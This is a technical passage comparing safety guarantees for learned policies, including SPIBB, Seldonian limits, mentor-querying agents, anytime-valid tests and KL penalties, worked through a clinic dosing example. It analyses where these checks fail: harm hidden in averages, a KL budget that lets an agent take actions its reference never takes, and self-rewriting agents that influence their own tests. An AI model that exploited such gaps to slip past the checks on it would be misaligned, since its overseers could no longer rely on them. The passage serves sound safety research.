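If a grave harm has a reward of 0 and no outcome has a reward above 1, a policy that harms a share h of its patients has a return of at most 1 − h. A guaranteed return of 0.71 therefore ensures only that no more than 29% of patients suffer the harm. In the clinic, the best outcome of a known dose has a reward of 0.80, which lowers the limit to about 11%. Any shortfall that the guarantee permits raises the limit.

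A guarantee on the return alone would limit the harm to 1 in 10,000 only if the guaranteed return were at least 0.9999. A return that high is possible only if nearly every unharmed patient counts as a full success, and such a reward could hardly distinguish A from U. The permitted shortfall ζ would also have to be tiny. With ζ = 0.0001, the formula that Laroche and colleagues start from requires about 4.4 billion records of each dose.

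The insulin study includes a version of this problem. In one set of extra trials, Thomas and colleagues replaced the limit on low blood sugar with a requirement that the expected return not fall, and the algorithm met it. But as they note in the supplement, the return weighs low blood sugar against high, so this requirement permits more low blood sugar, the more dangerous of the two, if high blood sugar falls enough.

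### Putting the harm in the reward

One could object that the clinic chose the wrong reward and should penalize a grave harm far more than a missed benefit. If the reward for the harm is −c instead of 0, the mean reward of A is 0.7992 − 0.001c, which is below U's 0.70 only if c is more than 99.2. Without this penalty, the mean rewards of the two doses differ by only about 0.1.

The penalty that makes A and U equal depends on how often A does harm, which the clinic doesn't know. If the harm rate is p, the penalty is 0.1/p − 0.8, which is about 9 for a rate of 1 in 100 and about 999 for 1 in 10,000. Thomas and colleagues found the same difficulty in their artificial example about job applicants. To keep the average gap between two groups below 0.1, the penalty weight had to be about 4.9, which they could work out only with far more data than a user would normally have. They prefer to let the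 user set a limit on the harm itself, because the user already understands its units. A clinician can understand a limit of 1 in 10,000 without knowing anything about dose A.

Large penalties also make the estimates much less certain. Rewards now run from about −99 to 1, a range about a hundred times as wide as before. For bounds that depend only on the range, the margin of error grows with the range and shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so they need about ten thousand times as much data for the same margin. With Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a dose's mean reward to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 184 patients on the old scale and about 1.8 million on the new one. SPIBB's theoretical threshold grows with the square of the largest possible return, so it rises by about the same factor.

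A bound that uses the variance of the recorded results is tighter, because most patients on A have the same result. The bound from high-confidence policy improvement, applied directly to patients who received A, would need about 21,000 of them for the same precision, but the clinic's log has only 1,000.

With the wider range, a pessimistic rule's margins on the clinic's log are about 1.6 for U and 4.9 for A, so it chooses U for everybody. It would make the same choice if A were harmless, because margins this large make the choice depend only on the number of records.

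Methods that rely on the estimates themselves have the opposite problem. The probability that none of the 1,000 patients on A suffered the harm is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case A's average in the log is 0.80 and the program never applies the penalty, so SPIBB with a threshold of 10 or 100 would give A to everybody, even with a penalty of a million. Thomas and colleagues point out that, with penalties in general, an algorithm with little data can find a solution that shows no bad behavior on the records but a great deal of it in use.

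Still, a good argument for penalties is that they weigh harm against benefit. A clinic that really counts one grave harm as a loss of 50 units should use A, because the benefit to the other 999 patients adds up to about 100. A fixed limit on harm would rule out A however large that benefit became. A defender of penalties can reply to Thomas and colleagues that a limit also contains a value judgment, but one that nobody has to state.

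### A limit on the harm itself

A Seldonian limit set at the clinician's own harm rate rules out any policy that gives A to more than 10% of patients, including "always A". A policy that gives A to fewer patients earns less than the clinician does. The clinician's mixture is therefore already the best allowed policy that uses only U and A, and the correct answer is No Solution Found. More data would not change that unless the clinic discovered which patients A harms or found a better dose.

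To apply the limit, however, the clinic has to know how often the harm occurs, and estimating the rate of a rare harm takes a large sample. If n patients receive a dose and none suffers the harm, the clinic can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below p once (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05. For p = 1 in 10,000, this takes about 30,000 harm-free patients. The clinician gives A to one patient in ten, so the log would have to cover about 300,000 people. With a thousand harm-free patients, the clinic can conclude only that the rate is below about 1 in 330, which is 30 times the clinician's overall rate.

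A dose also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate of harm were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of no harm among 30,000 patients would be only 5%. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would be 74%.

The clinician's own rate of harm is also uncertain. If the log records no harm, her true rate could be zero, so an exact comparison with her could never certify a dose that might cause harm. The user would have to set a fixed limit on the rate of harm instead.

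The t-test that makes Seldonian algorithms practical is unsafe here. The algorithm in the 2019 supplement sets its margin by the spread of the harm scores. If the log contains no harm, every score is 0, so the spread and the margin are also 0. The algorithm then accepts "always A" as no worse than the clinician and chooses it because it has the highest return. This would happen in 37% of logs, although the user asked for at most 5%. The t-test assumes that averages are normally distributed, which is far from true when the expected number of harms in the log is 1.

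In the insulin study the harm was much more common, occurring about 1% of the time under the old settings, and the graded measure of low blood sugar gave some information on most days. A clinic could use a similar measure if a blood test showed early signs of the harm in many patients. The constraint would then apply to the test result, and its protection against the harm would depend on how well the result predicts it.

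An average can also hide harm that is concentrated in a few patients. Suppose all of A's harms fall on 1% of patients, who each face a 10% risk. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, so a limit on that rate does not distinguish this case from one in which every patient faces the same risk. Thomas and colleagues stress that their insulin guarantee applies to one person's own treatment, whereas studies of dose calculators usually show an improvement across a population. They could offer this because the same person eats several meals a day for months. The clinic sees each patient once, so it could at most set a limit for each group, and every group would need its own 30,000 patients.

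### No worse on every count

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches. The user supplies several rewards, such as benefit and freedom from harm, and a weight for each. The algorithm maximises the weighted sum, but with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy must also fall no more than ζ below the baseline on each reward. A badly chosen weight lowers performance but does not remove this protection. The paper also shows that applying the safety condition only to the weighted sum does not protect the individual rewards.

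Satija and colleagues' algorithm keeps Soft-SPIBB's budget for departures from the baseline. It also requires the new choice of actions in every state to be at least as good as the baseline's for each reward, according to the estimated model. Adding rewards takes very little extra data, because the error terms grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rewards. The researchers tested the algorithm on a grid and on hospital data about treating sepsis with fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

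If the clinic's log contains one harm from A, the extra condition stops A's share from rising above 10%. If the log contains none, both doses look equally harmless and only the budget limits A's share. A budget of 0.05 then lets that share rise to nearly half, which raises the true harm rate to between 4 and 5 in 10,000. The guarantee still holds because it allows each reward to fall short by up to 0.05, which for a harm scored −1 means 500 extra harms per 10,000 patients. A budget small enough to guarantee at most 1 extra harm per 10,000 patients would let A's share grow by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

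### What the mentor guarantees allow

Dose N is not chosen under any of the guarantees so far, because the log has no evidence in its favour. The agents with a mentor also avoid it, with high probability or with certainty, as long as the clinician never gives it. They differ in how they treat A.

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem no longer restricts dose A once the clinician has given it, which happens after about ten queries on average.

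Their performance theorem goes further and in effect requires A for every patient. If the agent cares only about the current patient and a grave harm pays 0.01 instead of 0, U is worth 0.70 and the clinician's policy 0.7099. The agent's own choice must in the limit be worth at least as much as the clinician's, so it must be A. This matches the coin-flip example, with A in place of heads.

The safety theorem does cover some events involving the share of A, such as "more than 15% of the first 10,000 patients have received A". But, as in the coin-flip example, the mentor may take the last step.

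The guarantee in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* is stricter. It needs a mentor who always takes the same action for the same kind of patient, so suppose the clinician gives A to the one patient in ten who has a certain trait and U to everyone else. The trait must be clearly present or absent, because local generalization rules out a jump of 0.001 in risk between two almost identical patients.

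Over 10,000 patients, the clinician avoids every grave harm with a probability of about 0.37. "Always A" avoids them all with a probability of about 0.00005, so its regret is about 0.37, nearly the maximum. To keep regret below 0.01, the agent can give A to at most 27 patients who would otherwise have received U. It can also give U to everyone, because the guarantee limits only harm, not lost benefit.

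This protection weakens in longer runs, because the clinician herself is almost certain to cause a harm at some point. The paper proves the same kind of bound for the sum of the risks, which avoids this problem. By this measure, "always A" causes 9 extra harms on average over 10,000 patients and 90 over 100,000. The sum also suits a clinic better, since a clinic keeps treating patients after one is injured.

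The table compares the guarantees, assuming that the conditions of each one hold.

| Guarantee | A for everybody? | Harm it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Return at least the clinician's | Yes | Up to about 11% of patients |
| SPIBB | Yes, once A has enough records | About 11%, and more with a permitted shortfall |
| Return close to the best covered policy | Yes, as the best covered policy | 1 in 1,000 with unlimited data, more with less |
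| Seldonian limit at the clinician's rate | No | 1 in 10,000, except with probability δ |
| Pessimistic agent, performance | Yes, in the limit | Up to about 11% in the limit |
| Pessimistic agent, precedent | Yes, after the clinician's first use | No limit on harm from A |
| Querying imitator | No, at most 20% of patients | 2 in 10,000 |
| Asking for help | No, in a run of 10,000 | The harm from about 27 extra patients on A, at a regret of 0.01 |

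### Looking at the worst outcomes

A middle option is to keep a single reward but measure bad outcomes instead of the average. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at 1% is the average over the worst 1% of outcomes. The user doesn't have to list the harms, as long as they receive low reward.

The CVaR level matters as much as a penalty does. The worst 1% of the clinician's patients average a reward of 0.693. Under "always A" the worst 1% average 0.72, because a tenth of them suffer the harm and the others still get 0.80. "Always A" therefore has the higher CVaR at 1%. At 0.1%, the clinician scores 0.63 and "always A" scores 0. The ranking reverses at about 0.73%, which nobody could calculate without knowing A's harm rate. The data problem also remains, because the worst 0.1% of 1,000 patients is one patient. Thomas and colleagues group risk-sensitive objectives with penalties, as methods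 that require knowledge of the problem to set the balance.

CVaR results also need careful reading, because the worst 1% in Laroche and colleagues' experiments are training runs, not patients. If SPIBB returned "always A" for all 100,000 logs, its worst 1% of runs would score 0.7992, well above the baseline, but each policy would harm ten times as many patients as the clinician.

### Evidence that would settle it

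Part of the dispute is about values and can't be settled with logged data. Under "always A", 999 patients in every 1,000 get 0.10 more than they would from U, and one is gravely harmed. If the clinic's patients and doctors would accept that exchange, a return guarantee, with a penalty for the harm included in the reward, is the right kind of promise. If they would refuse it however large the gain to the other patients, they need a limit on the harm.

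The next step is to work out how many cases of the harm the log would be expected to contain if the new policy were dangerous. Detecting a dangerous dose takes fewer patients than showing that a dose is safe. If the clinic rejected any dose after three grave harms in 7,000 patients, it would correctly reject A 97% of the time, and wrongly reject a dose with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 about 3% of the time. At present rates, a log of 70,000 patients would include 7,000 on A, about seven of whom would already have suffered the harm. Showing that a new dose is as safe as the clinician takes 30,000 patients without a single harm. If the log is much smaller than that, a certificate about a rare harm has to rest on other evidence, such as a graded warning sign that studies have linked to the harm.

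It also matters whether the harm comes from doing something new or from doing something familiar too often. Records of past accidents can help show which. If most of the accidents involved actions that nobody had tried before, the precedent theorem addresses the relevant danger, and a log of ordinary cases provides little information about it. If they involved ordinary treatments with a known small risk, as with dose A, precedent offers no protection, and the clinic has to count harms.

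## From which moment, and over how many updates, the comparison holds

The guarantees also differ in where the comparison starts. Safe policy improvement compares whole episodes from the starting state, so everything that follows from an early mistake counts against the policy. Cohen and Hutter's Corollary 6 compares the agent with its mentor from the history the agent has reached, however it got there.

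### Stuck at 0.1

Suppose that in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, Heaven gives a reward of 0.7 at every step forever and Hell gives 0.1. The mentor would go to Heaven, but the agent has gone to Hell. The agent now gets 0.1 per step, as would the mentor if it were in Hell. From this history on, the two do equally well and Corollary 6 holds exactly. But measured from the start, the agent gets 0.6 less per step than the mentor, which adds up to 600 over a thousand steps.

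Plaut and colleagues object that this kind of comparison allows catastrophic errors as long as the agent does as well as possible afterwards. Its defenders can answer that an agent without help cannot promise more. If two worlds differ only in which of two actions leads to Heaven, an agent that takes the first action with probability p loses on average 0.6(1 − p) per step in one world and 0.6p in the other. One of these losses is at least 0.3, however long the agent runs. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the general point that traps rule out sublinear regret (an average loss per step that shrinks to zero), even when the agent knows that its world is one of a finite list.

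Measuring from the start can also hide a loss that comes later. Suppose that 1 patient in 50 comes back to a clinic with a complication, and that a new policy gains 0.02 for everyone else but loses 0.5 for these patients. Its expected return is higher by 0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0096, so it passes a comparison made from the first visit. A doctor treating one of the patients who came back would reject it, because it lowers their expected return by 0.5.

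Comparing whole episodes also assumes that there will be more of them. In a clinic, each patient is a new episode, so a policy that did badly with one starts afresh with the next, whereas an agent with a single long history never starts again.

### What the precedent theorem adds

Theorem 11 partly closes the gap that Corollary 6 leaves. Taking the action that leads to Hell is an event that the mentor never causes. If β is high enough, the agent will probably go its whole lifetime without causing it either.

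The theorem does not give the same protection against damage that builds up from familiar actions. Suppose that an antibiotic stops working permanently once more than half of a clinic's patients have received it, and that the clinician prescribes it to one patient in ten. Each prescription then has a precedent, but crossing the halfway mark does not, so a very pessimistic agent would probably not cross it. The agent could still bring the share close to one half, and the clinician, answering a query, could then write the prescription that crosses it. The agent and the clinician would be equally badly off from then on, and under Corollary 6 they would count as equal. Neither theorem limits how much reward the agent loses compared with a run in which the clinician had treated everybody.

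### Two runs from the same start

Plaut and colleagues prove a limit of that kind. Their paper, first posted in 2025, appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They imagine running the agent and the mentor separately, each for T steps from the same starting state, and define the regret as

E[ Σₜ r(sₜᵐ, π_m(sₜᵐ)) − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Here r is the reward, sₜ and aₜ are the agent's state and action at step t, and sₜᵐ is the state the mentor would have reached by step t. An agent now has a regret of 0.6 for every step it spends in Hell.

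The proof splits this regret in two. Action-based regret is the reward the agent loses by acting differently from the mentor in the states the agent visits. State-based regret is how much less reward the mentor's choices would get in the agent's states than in the mentor's. In Hell, all actions give the same reward, so the action-based regret is zero and the whole 0.6 is state-based. A comparison made only in the agent's own states leaves out this loss.

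The algorithm comes from a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a method for an easier problem into one for a harder problem:

1. The chain starts with a method that learns to predict the mentor when it sees the mentor's choice at every step. The new version sees the choice only at randomly selected steps, k of them on average. The limit on its mistakes becomes T/k times as large as the original method's limit over k steps.
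2. The agent follows this predictor in familiar cases and otherwise asks, as in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. If a case counts as familiar only when a matching stored answer lies within a distance ε, a mistake adds a risk of at most Lε.
3. The same algorithm, unchanged, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If the total extra risk is at most R, the regret is at most (T + 1)R.

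The third step works because any departure from where the mentor would have gone can count as a "catastrophe". The proof lets the payoff at each step be the probability of moving into some chosen set of states. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behavior doesn't depend on them, and the limit R must hold whichever set is chosen. The agent's probability of being in any set of states therefore stays within R of the mentor's. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this difference reduces the agent's reward by at most R per step, or TR in total, and its own wrong actions reduce it by at most another R.

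Over 100 million steps, with states described by a single number and L = 1, the agent queries the mentor about a million times and makes about 100 mistakes, if we ignore constants and logarithms. With ε = 0.0001, each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.0001, so the total extra risk is about 0.01 and the regret is about a million, or 0.01 per step. The regret is an average over possible runs, so the guarantee allows both an agent that loses 1% of the reward in every run and one that has a 1% chance of losing everything at the start.

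### What the result assumes and costs

Theorem 10, the final result, states that both the regret and the number of queries grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of measurements that describe a state. It needs several conditions:

- Local generalization applies to the movement between states. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the next state change by at most L times the distance.
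- The mentor takes one fixed action in each state and follows a policy from a learnable class, as in the earlier result on catastrophe.
- The agent observes the whole state.

The guarantee does not require the mentor to be optimal or the agent to see any rewards. In Heaven or Hell, the agent has no stored cases at the first step, so it asks the mentor, who sends it to Heaven.

The average regret falls as slowly as the share of queries does. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 10⁸ steps for one measurement and 10¹² for two. Irreversibility doesn't seem to be the cause of the slow rate. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko proved a bound with the same exponent in 2012 for environments where every error is recoverable.

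Two earlier results avoid this exponent, one by Kosoy and one by Maillard and colleagues, also from 2019. Both assume a finite number of states, so the agent can eventually ask about every state, and both bounds grow in proportion to that number. The advantage is limited because the number of states can be very large. Ten measurements with ten possible values each give 10¹⁰ states. Plaut and colleagues add that the bound of Maillard and colleagues contains a quantity that depends on the particular environment, while their own bound covers the worst case among all environments that meet their conditions.

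Kosoy's agent has to keep a Bayesian belief over a finite list of possible environments, but it can do better than its mentor. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent's reward approaches the best possible. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent's reward approaches the mentor's.

All of these agents need a mentor to answer their requests for help. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, and still achieves sublinear regret when inputs arrive independently. That suits a program that can decline a case, but an autonomous car on a motorway can't abstain.

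### Twenty updates at 5% each

A company that retrains from logs may replace its policy many times. Each test in high-confidence policy improvement has probability at most δ of accepting a policy that performs below the floor. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) also claimed that the probability of at least one such error over k rounds was at most min{1, 2δ}. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to min{1, kδ}. With δ = 0.05, a company that retrains its advertising policy every day would reach a bound of 1 after 20 days, and the bound would then no longer limit the probability of an error.

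The true probability may be much lower. If the rounds were independent, it would be at most 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But the rounds share training data, and according to the erratum, nobody has yet shown whether this bound holds. The low error rates in the 2015 experiments don't settle the question, because those experiments used a version that keeps its test records after a new policy goes into use. The old records help decide which policy runs next, so they influence the candidates that they later test. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the exact guarantee for this version lasts only until the first change of policy.

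The simplest repair is to give each of 20 tests a δ of 0.0025. The number of records a test needs for the same margin grows with ln(2/δ), which rises from 3.7 to 6.7, so each test needs only about 1.8 times as much data. But someone has to fix the number of tests in advance.

### A floor that stays and a baseline that moves

Even if no test ever makes an error, the policy can get worse over a series of updates. If each new policy's return may be 0.02 lower than that of the policy it replaces, the permitted loss after 20 updates is 0.4. The table starts from a return of 0.71, as in the clinic.

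| Each new policy must match | Permitted loss per update | Lowest return allowed after 20 updates |
|---|---|---|
| The original policy | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| The original policy | None | 0.71 |
| The policy it replaces | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| The policy it replaces | None | 0.71, or that of the best policy so far if higher |

In the third row, every update is "no worse" than the last by the agreed standard, but the clinic ends up with less than half of what it started with. Dividing the permitted loss per update by 20 would limit the total loss to 0.02, but a margin one-twentieth the size usually requires about 400 times as much data.

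A fixed floor prevents the gradual decline but doesn't protect later gains. If the clinic rises from 0.71 to 0.80, a later update may go back to 0.71 and still pass. Thomas and colleagues think a fixed floor suits a user who still needs convincing to replace the old policy. They also let the user raise the floor to the estimated performance of the best or latest policy. But if each new estimate is 0.02 too low, the errors accumulate just as permitted losses do.

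### Tests that stay valid while the data arrive

Ordinary tests also require the user to decide beforehand how much data to collect. A clinic that checks the result after every hundred patients and stops at the first pass is more likely to get a pass by chance. An *anytime-valid* test allows such checks because its error limit holds at all sample sizes at once.

One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that a policy's average cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below some value m. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each result Y multiplies it by 1 + λ(m − Y), where the gambler chooses λ before seeing Y. If the true average is m, the bets are fair, and if it is higher, they lose money on average. In either case, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, if m = 0.5, λ = 1, α = 0.05 and every result is 0.1, the money grows by a factor of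 1.4 each time and passes 20 after nine results. The gambler can then stop and conclude that the average cost is below 0.5. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof relies on the same argument about fair bets.

Several recent tests use sequential methods for a single comparison. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares two robot policies and can stop early, which saves time on the real robot. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) tracks several policies, including the one that generates the data, on a single data stream and drops those that are clearly not the best. In a simulated example with six policies and 5,000 observations, only the best one remained. This method covers only one-step decisions. Neither method controls the error over a chain of replacements.

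Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, do control it. Their method, Dejavu, trains candidates in a simulator and tests each one on records from the current policy, using importance weights and the betting test. A poor simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, but candidates may need more real data to pass.

To cover an unlimited number of tests, they divide a single error budget α into shares that add up to the whole. In the simplest version, the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. With α = 0.05, the first test may err with probability at most 0.025 and the twentieth with probability at most 0.00012. The gambler has to reach 40 units in the first test and 8,400 in the twentieth, which takes about two and a half times as much growth on a logarithmic scale.

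Dejavu uses the error budget more carefully. It reuses the data for the next candidate after a refusal, and the error allowance for the next test after a pass. Reusing the allowance doesn't weaken the guarantee, because if the accepted policy was safe, the test made no error, and if it was unsafe, the error that the budget covers has already happened. The allowance for each test therefore rises instead of shrinking during an unbroken run of accepted policies.

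Each test uses the same cost limit, so small losses can't add up as they do in the third row of the table. The policy can also change a lot through small updates. In the clinic, going straight to "always A" gives some patients a weight of 10. If each update raises A's share by at most half of its current value, no weight exceeds 1.5, and the clinic can raise that share from 10% to 100% in six updates. Each update needs its own test, though, and the cost limit would have to be high enough to allow the extra harm.

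The guarantee covers only cost. Nothing in the test stops the reward from falling, unless the user defines lost reward as the cost. It also depends on some demanding conditions:

- The first policy must be safe, or must pass a test of its own.
- The real environment must stay the same over the whole series of updates.
- Developers may not use the current policy's real-world records or test results to design the next candidate. An engineer who looks at why a candidate failed and corrects the fault breaks this rule.
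- The importance weights must stay below a known limit. Dejavu cuts off larger ones, which makes the estimated cost too low, so here the cut errs on the unsafe side.

### Updates that an agent makes to itself

The condition that the environment stays the same is hardest to meet when a program produces its own updates. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) considers a language-model agent that rewrites its own instructions and tools. The model stays frozen, and every rewrite has to pass an anytime-valid test that draws on one fixed error budget. The design builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025. They limit the chance of accepting even one bad change because they regard an accepted change as irreversible.

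However, such an agent also influences the data it learns from and the tests it faces. Sengupta points out that the proof of the guarantee then no longer applies, though this doesn't show that the guarantee fails, and leaves it as an open conjecture whether such guarantees survive. Earlier work on prediction gives some hope that they do, since Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that repeated retraining can still converge if each new model changes its own data only slightly.

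Sengupta tried the system on 52 software repair tasks. In single runs, it solved 28 tasks instead of 24 with one strong base model and 34 instead of 29 with another. These runs left out the statistical test for changes to the agent's instructions and tools because it took too long, so they provide no evidence about whether the error budget holds.

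## When the baseline is poor or known only through a model

A guarantee of "no worse than the baseline" is most useful when the baseline is good and somebody knows exactly what it does, but either condition can fail.

### A bad clinician

Suppose dose U has an expected return of only 0.30 for the clinic's patients instead of 0.70. The clinician's 90/10 mixture then has an expected return of 0.35. A new policy with the same expected return is "no worse than the baseline", no matter how much better the patients could have done.

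One can reply that a relative guarantee sets only a minimum, and that a low minimum is easy to exceed. "Always A" now beats the clinician by 0.45 instead of 0.09, so the importance-weighted test could accept it with a log of about 600 patients rather than about 9,000.

This works only because the clinician sometimes gave A. If she had given everybody U, nobody could learn from the log which dose was better, however large the log was. The user can set an absolute floor, such as 0.60, but the algorithm would then output No Solution Found, and the old policy would stay in use with its return of 0.30. Keeping the old policy protects patients only if that policy was acceptable.

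A mentor's weakness may show only in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and Hutter criticise designs in which someone watches the agent and intervenes, because that person might not recognise the steps that lead to a complicated failure. In their own design, the mentor only sets a lower limit on the agent's performance, and the safety comes from the agent's pessimism.

That reply doesn't cover a mentor who has to act in a situation she would never have reached alone. Suppose the agent's treatment puts patients in a condition the clinician has never seen, and the agent then queries her. She gives U, as she usually does, and in this condition U is fatal. The safety theorem allows this because the mentor chose the action. A more pessimistic agent would have handed control to her before it created the new condition, provided its models could detect the step that led there.

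A mediocre mentor also makes the performance guarantee less valuable. Cohen and Hutter know of only one stronger result for agents in general environments, *asymptotic optimality*, which means that the agent eventually does as well as possible. They cite a proof that this property rules out safe behavior. They argue informally that their agent would still outperform a human. With β near 0, it plans with its single most probable model and should be close to optimal, unlike a human. Raising β makes the agent more pessimistic, but it should keep some of this advantage unless performance drops suddenly.

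### Copying an estimate

SPIBB has to know the baseline's probabilities in order to copy them. Hospital records and logs of conversations show what people did, but not how likely they were to do it. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes therefore estimate the baseline from the log, in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*. For each state, their estimate is the share of visits on which the log shows each action,

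π̂_b(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s),

or equal probabilities for all actions if the log never visits the state. SPIBB then runs as before with π̂_b in place of π_b.

The permitted shortfall below the *true* baseline becomes

ζ̂ = ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) ),

where R_max is the largest possible reward, N is the number of trajectories and the probability of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. The proof splits the shortfall into two parts. The new policy may fall below the estimated baseline, which the ordinary guarantee limits to ζ, and the estimated baseline may fall below the true one, which the second term limits. The estimate comes from the same log as everything else, and the proof deals with this partly by argument. It treats the estimate as a policy that could have produced the log, since it fits the log better than the true baseline does.

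No setting of the algorithm reduces the second term. If one could, Simão and colleagues point out, a user could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to improve on that policy. The term depends on the number of trajectories rather than the number of steps, because later states in a trajectory depend on earlier ones and a few long trajectories can be unrepresentative.

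In the clinic, with 10,000 patients and δ′ = 0.025, the extra term is 0.07, which is small compared with the shortfall of 0.30 or more that SPIBB's own theorem allows there. For an environment with 50 states and 4 actions and a log of 2,000 trajectories, the extra term is at least 0.78. Simão and colleagues' first experiment used logs of at most this size and had returns between 0 and 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing there.

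When the true baseline was nearly optimal, SPIBB nevertheless earned slightly more on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one, over 250,000 runs per setting. The suggested explanation is that the estimate gives the best action too much probability in some states and too little in others, and the algorithm can avoid the states where the error lowers its return. Safety suffered with very small logs, where the worst 1% of runs did about as badly as the estimated baseline, which was much worse than the true one. This disadvantage disappeared with about 100 trajectories. The paper reports similar results for a poor baseline but doesn't show them.

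The simulated helicopter was a harder test, because a neural network had to learn the baseline from the log. The true baseline scored 2.27 on average, but the network's imitation scored only 1.47 with 3,000 recorded transitions and 1.88 with 10,000. The table gives results over 1,000 logs of each size.

| Method | Beat the baseline (3,000) | Average return (3,000) | Beat the baseline (10,000) | Average return (10,000) |
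|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB, network's estimate | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100% | 3.54 |
| Soft-SPIBB, network's estimate | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
| RaMDP | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| Double-DQN, no safeguard | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

With 10,000 transitions, SPIBB performed almost as well with an estimated baseline as with the true one. With 3,000, SPIBB using the estimate was no better than the baseline on average, and a tenth of its policies scored 1.86 or less, a loss of at least 18%. It was still far safer than the methods that don't use a baseline. A bad estimate reduced Soft-SPIBB's performance less than SPIBB's.

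### When more data makes the error worse

A wrong baseline does more damage in a test that uses importance weights. For example, recording the clinician's share of A as 8% instead of 10% inflates the estimate for "always A" by a quarter. Suppose the reward is 0.60 for dose A and 0.70 for U. The clinician's mixture has an expected return of 0.69, but the estimated return of "always A" is 0.75.

With a log of 10,000 patients, the lower bound from high-confidence policy improvement is 0.67, and the test rejects the policy. With 100,000 patients, the bound rises to 0.73, and the test accepts it, although it lowers the return from 0.69 to 0.60. The same mistake is present with the smaller log, but the wider statistical margin keeps the test from accepting the policy.

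Counting the doses in the log would correct this error, but counting works only when many patients share a state. If every patient is different, a model has to estimate the probabilities, and its errors multiply over a course of treatment. A model that underestimates the probability of A by a fifth at every visit multiplies the weight of a patient who always received A by 1.25 per visit, or by about 9 over ten visits. The extra term in SPIBB's bound grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

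### The distance that a KL penalty measures

The trusted policy behind a language model is the behavior of the people who wrote its training text, and nobody can write down the probability that they would write a given text. Developers first train a *base model* to predict such text. In *Lecture 10* of his course on the later stages of training, Lambert explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. He adds that training on answers a program can check also uses regularization, but with different best practices.

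The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the new policy π from the reference β:

KL(π‖β) = Σₐ π(a) · ln( π(a) / β(a) ).

The KL divergence of π from β, measured in nats, is the average evidence an observer would collect that π rather than β was choosing the actions, if π was. The divergences of the single steps add up over a run. In the clinic, where the clinician gives A to 10% of patients, a policy that gives A to everybody has a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.3 nats per patient, and one that gives A to half has a divergence of 0.5. If a policy ever takes an action that the clinician never takes, its divergence is infinite.

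With a budget of b nats, an agent can always do anything that the reference does with probability e^(−b). For 10 nats, that is anything the reference does once in about 22,000 runs.

KL is attractive for safety mainly because it is infinite if a policy gives any probability to an action that the reference never takes. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* compares KL with *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 on that distance would allow dose N for one patient in ten, although the clinician never gives it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the reference is perfect.

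A small KL divergence from an expert also limits how far a policy's return and costs can differ from the expert's, a result that *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) restates from earlier work. The KL penalty has uses besides safety. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues write that it plays a pivotal role in making language model fine-tuning more efficient.

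### Close to the copy, far from the person

These benefits depend on closeness to the trusted policy itself. Cohen and colleagues use a coin example to show why closeness to an imitation is not enough. The trusted person always shows tails. The imitation shows heads once in 100 tosses, which is a good fit, since the divergence of the person from the imitation is only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes shows heads and the person never does.

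The problem is the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. Training on a person's recorded actions makes KL(person‖imitation) small, but the safety argument depends on KL(agent‖person). *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* notes that nobody can calculate this from demonstrations without the person's action probabilities.

In the clinic, an imitator that gives N to one patient in 10,000 would match the records almost perfectly. An agent with a budget of 10 nats could then give N to the next patient with certainty, using 9.2 nats.

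### A double for every model

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues suggests that better imitation wouldn't remove this gap, even with an ideal imitator. This imitator predicts with a weighted average of every model that a computer can run, where each extra bit of program length halves a model's weight. People choose the first k actions, and then an agent tries to maximise its reward while staying close, in KL divergence, to the imitator.

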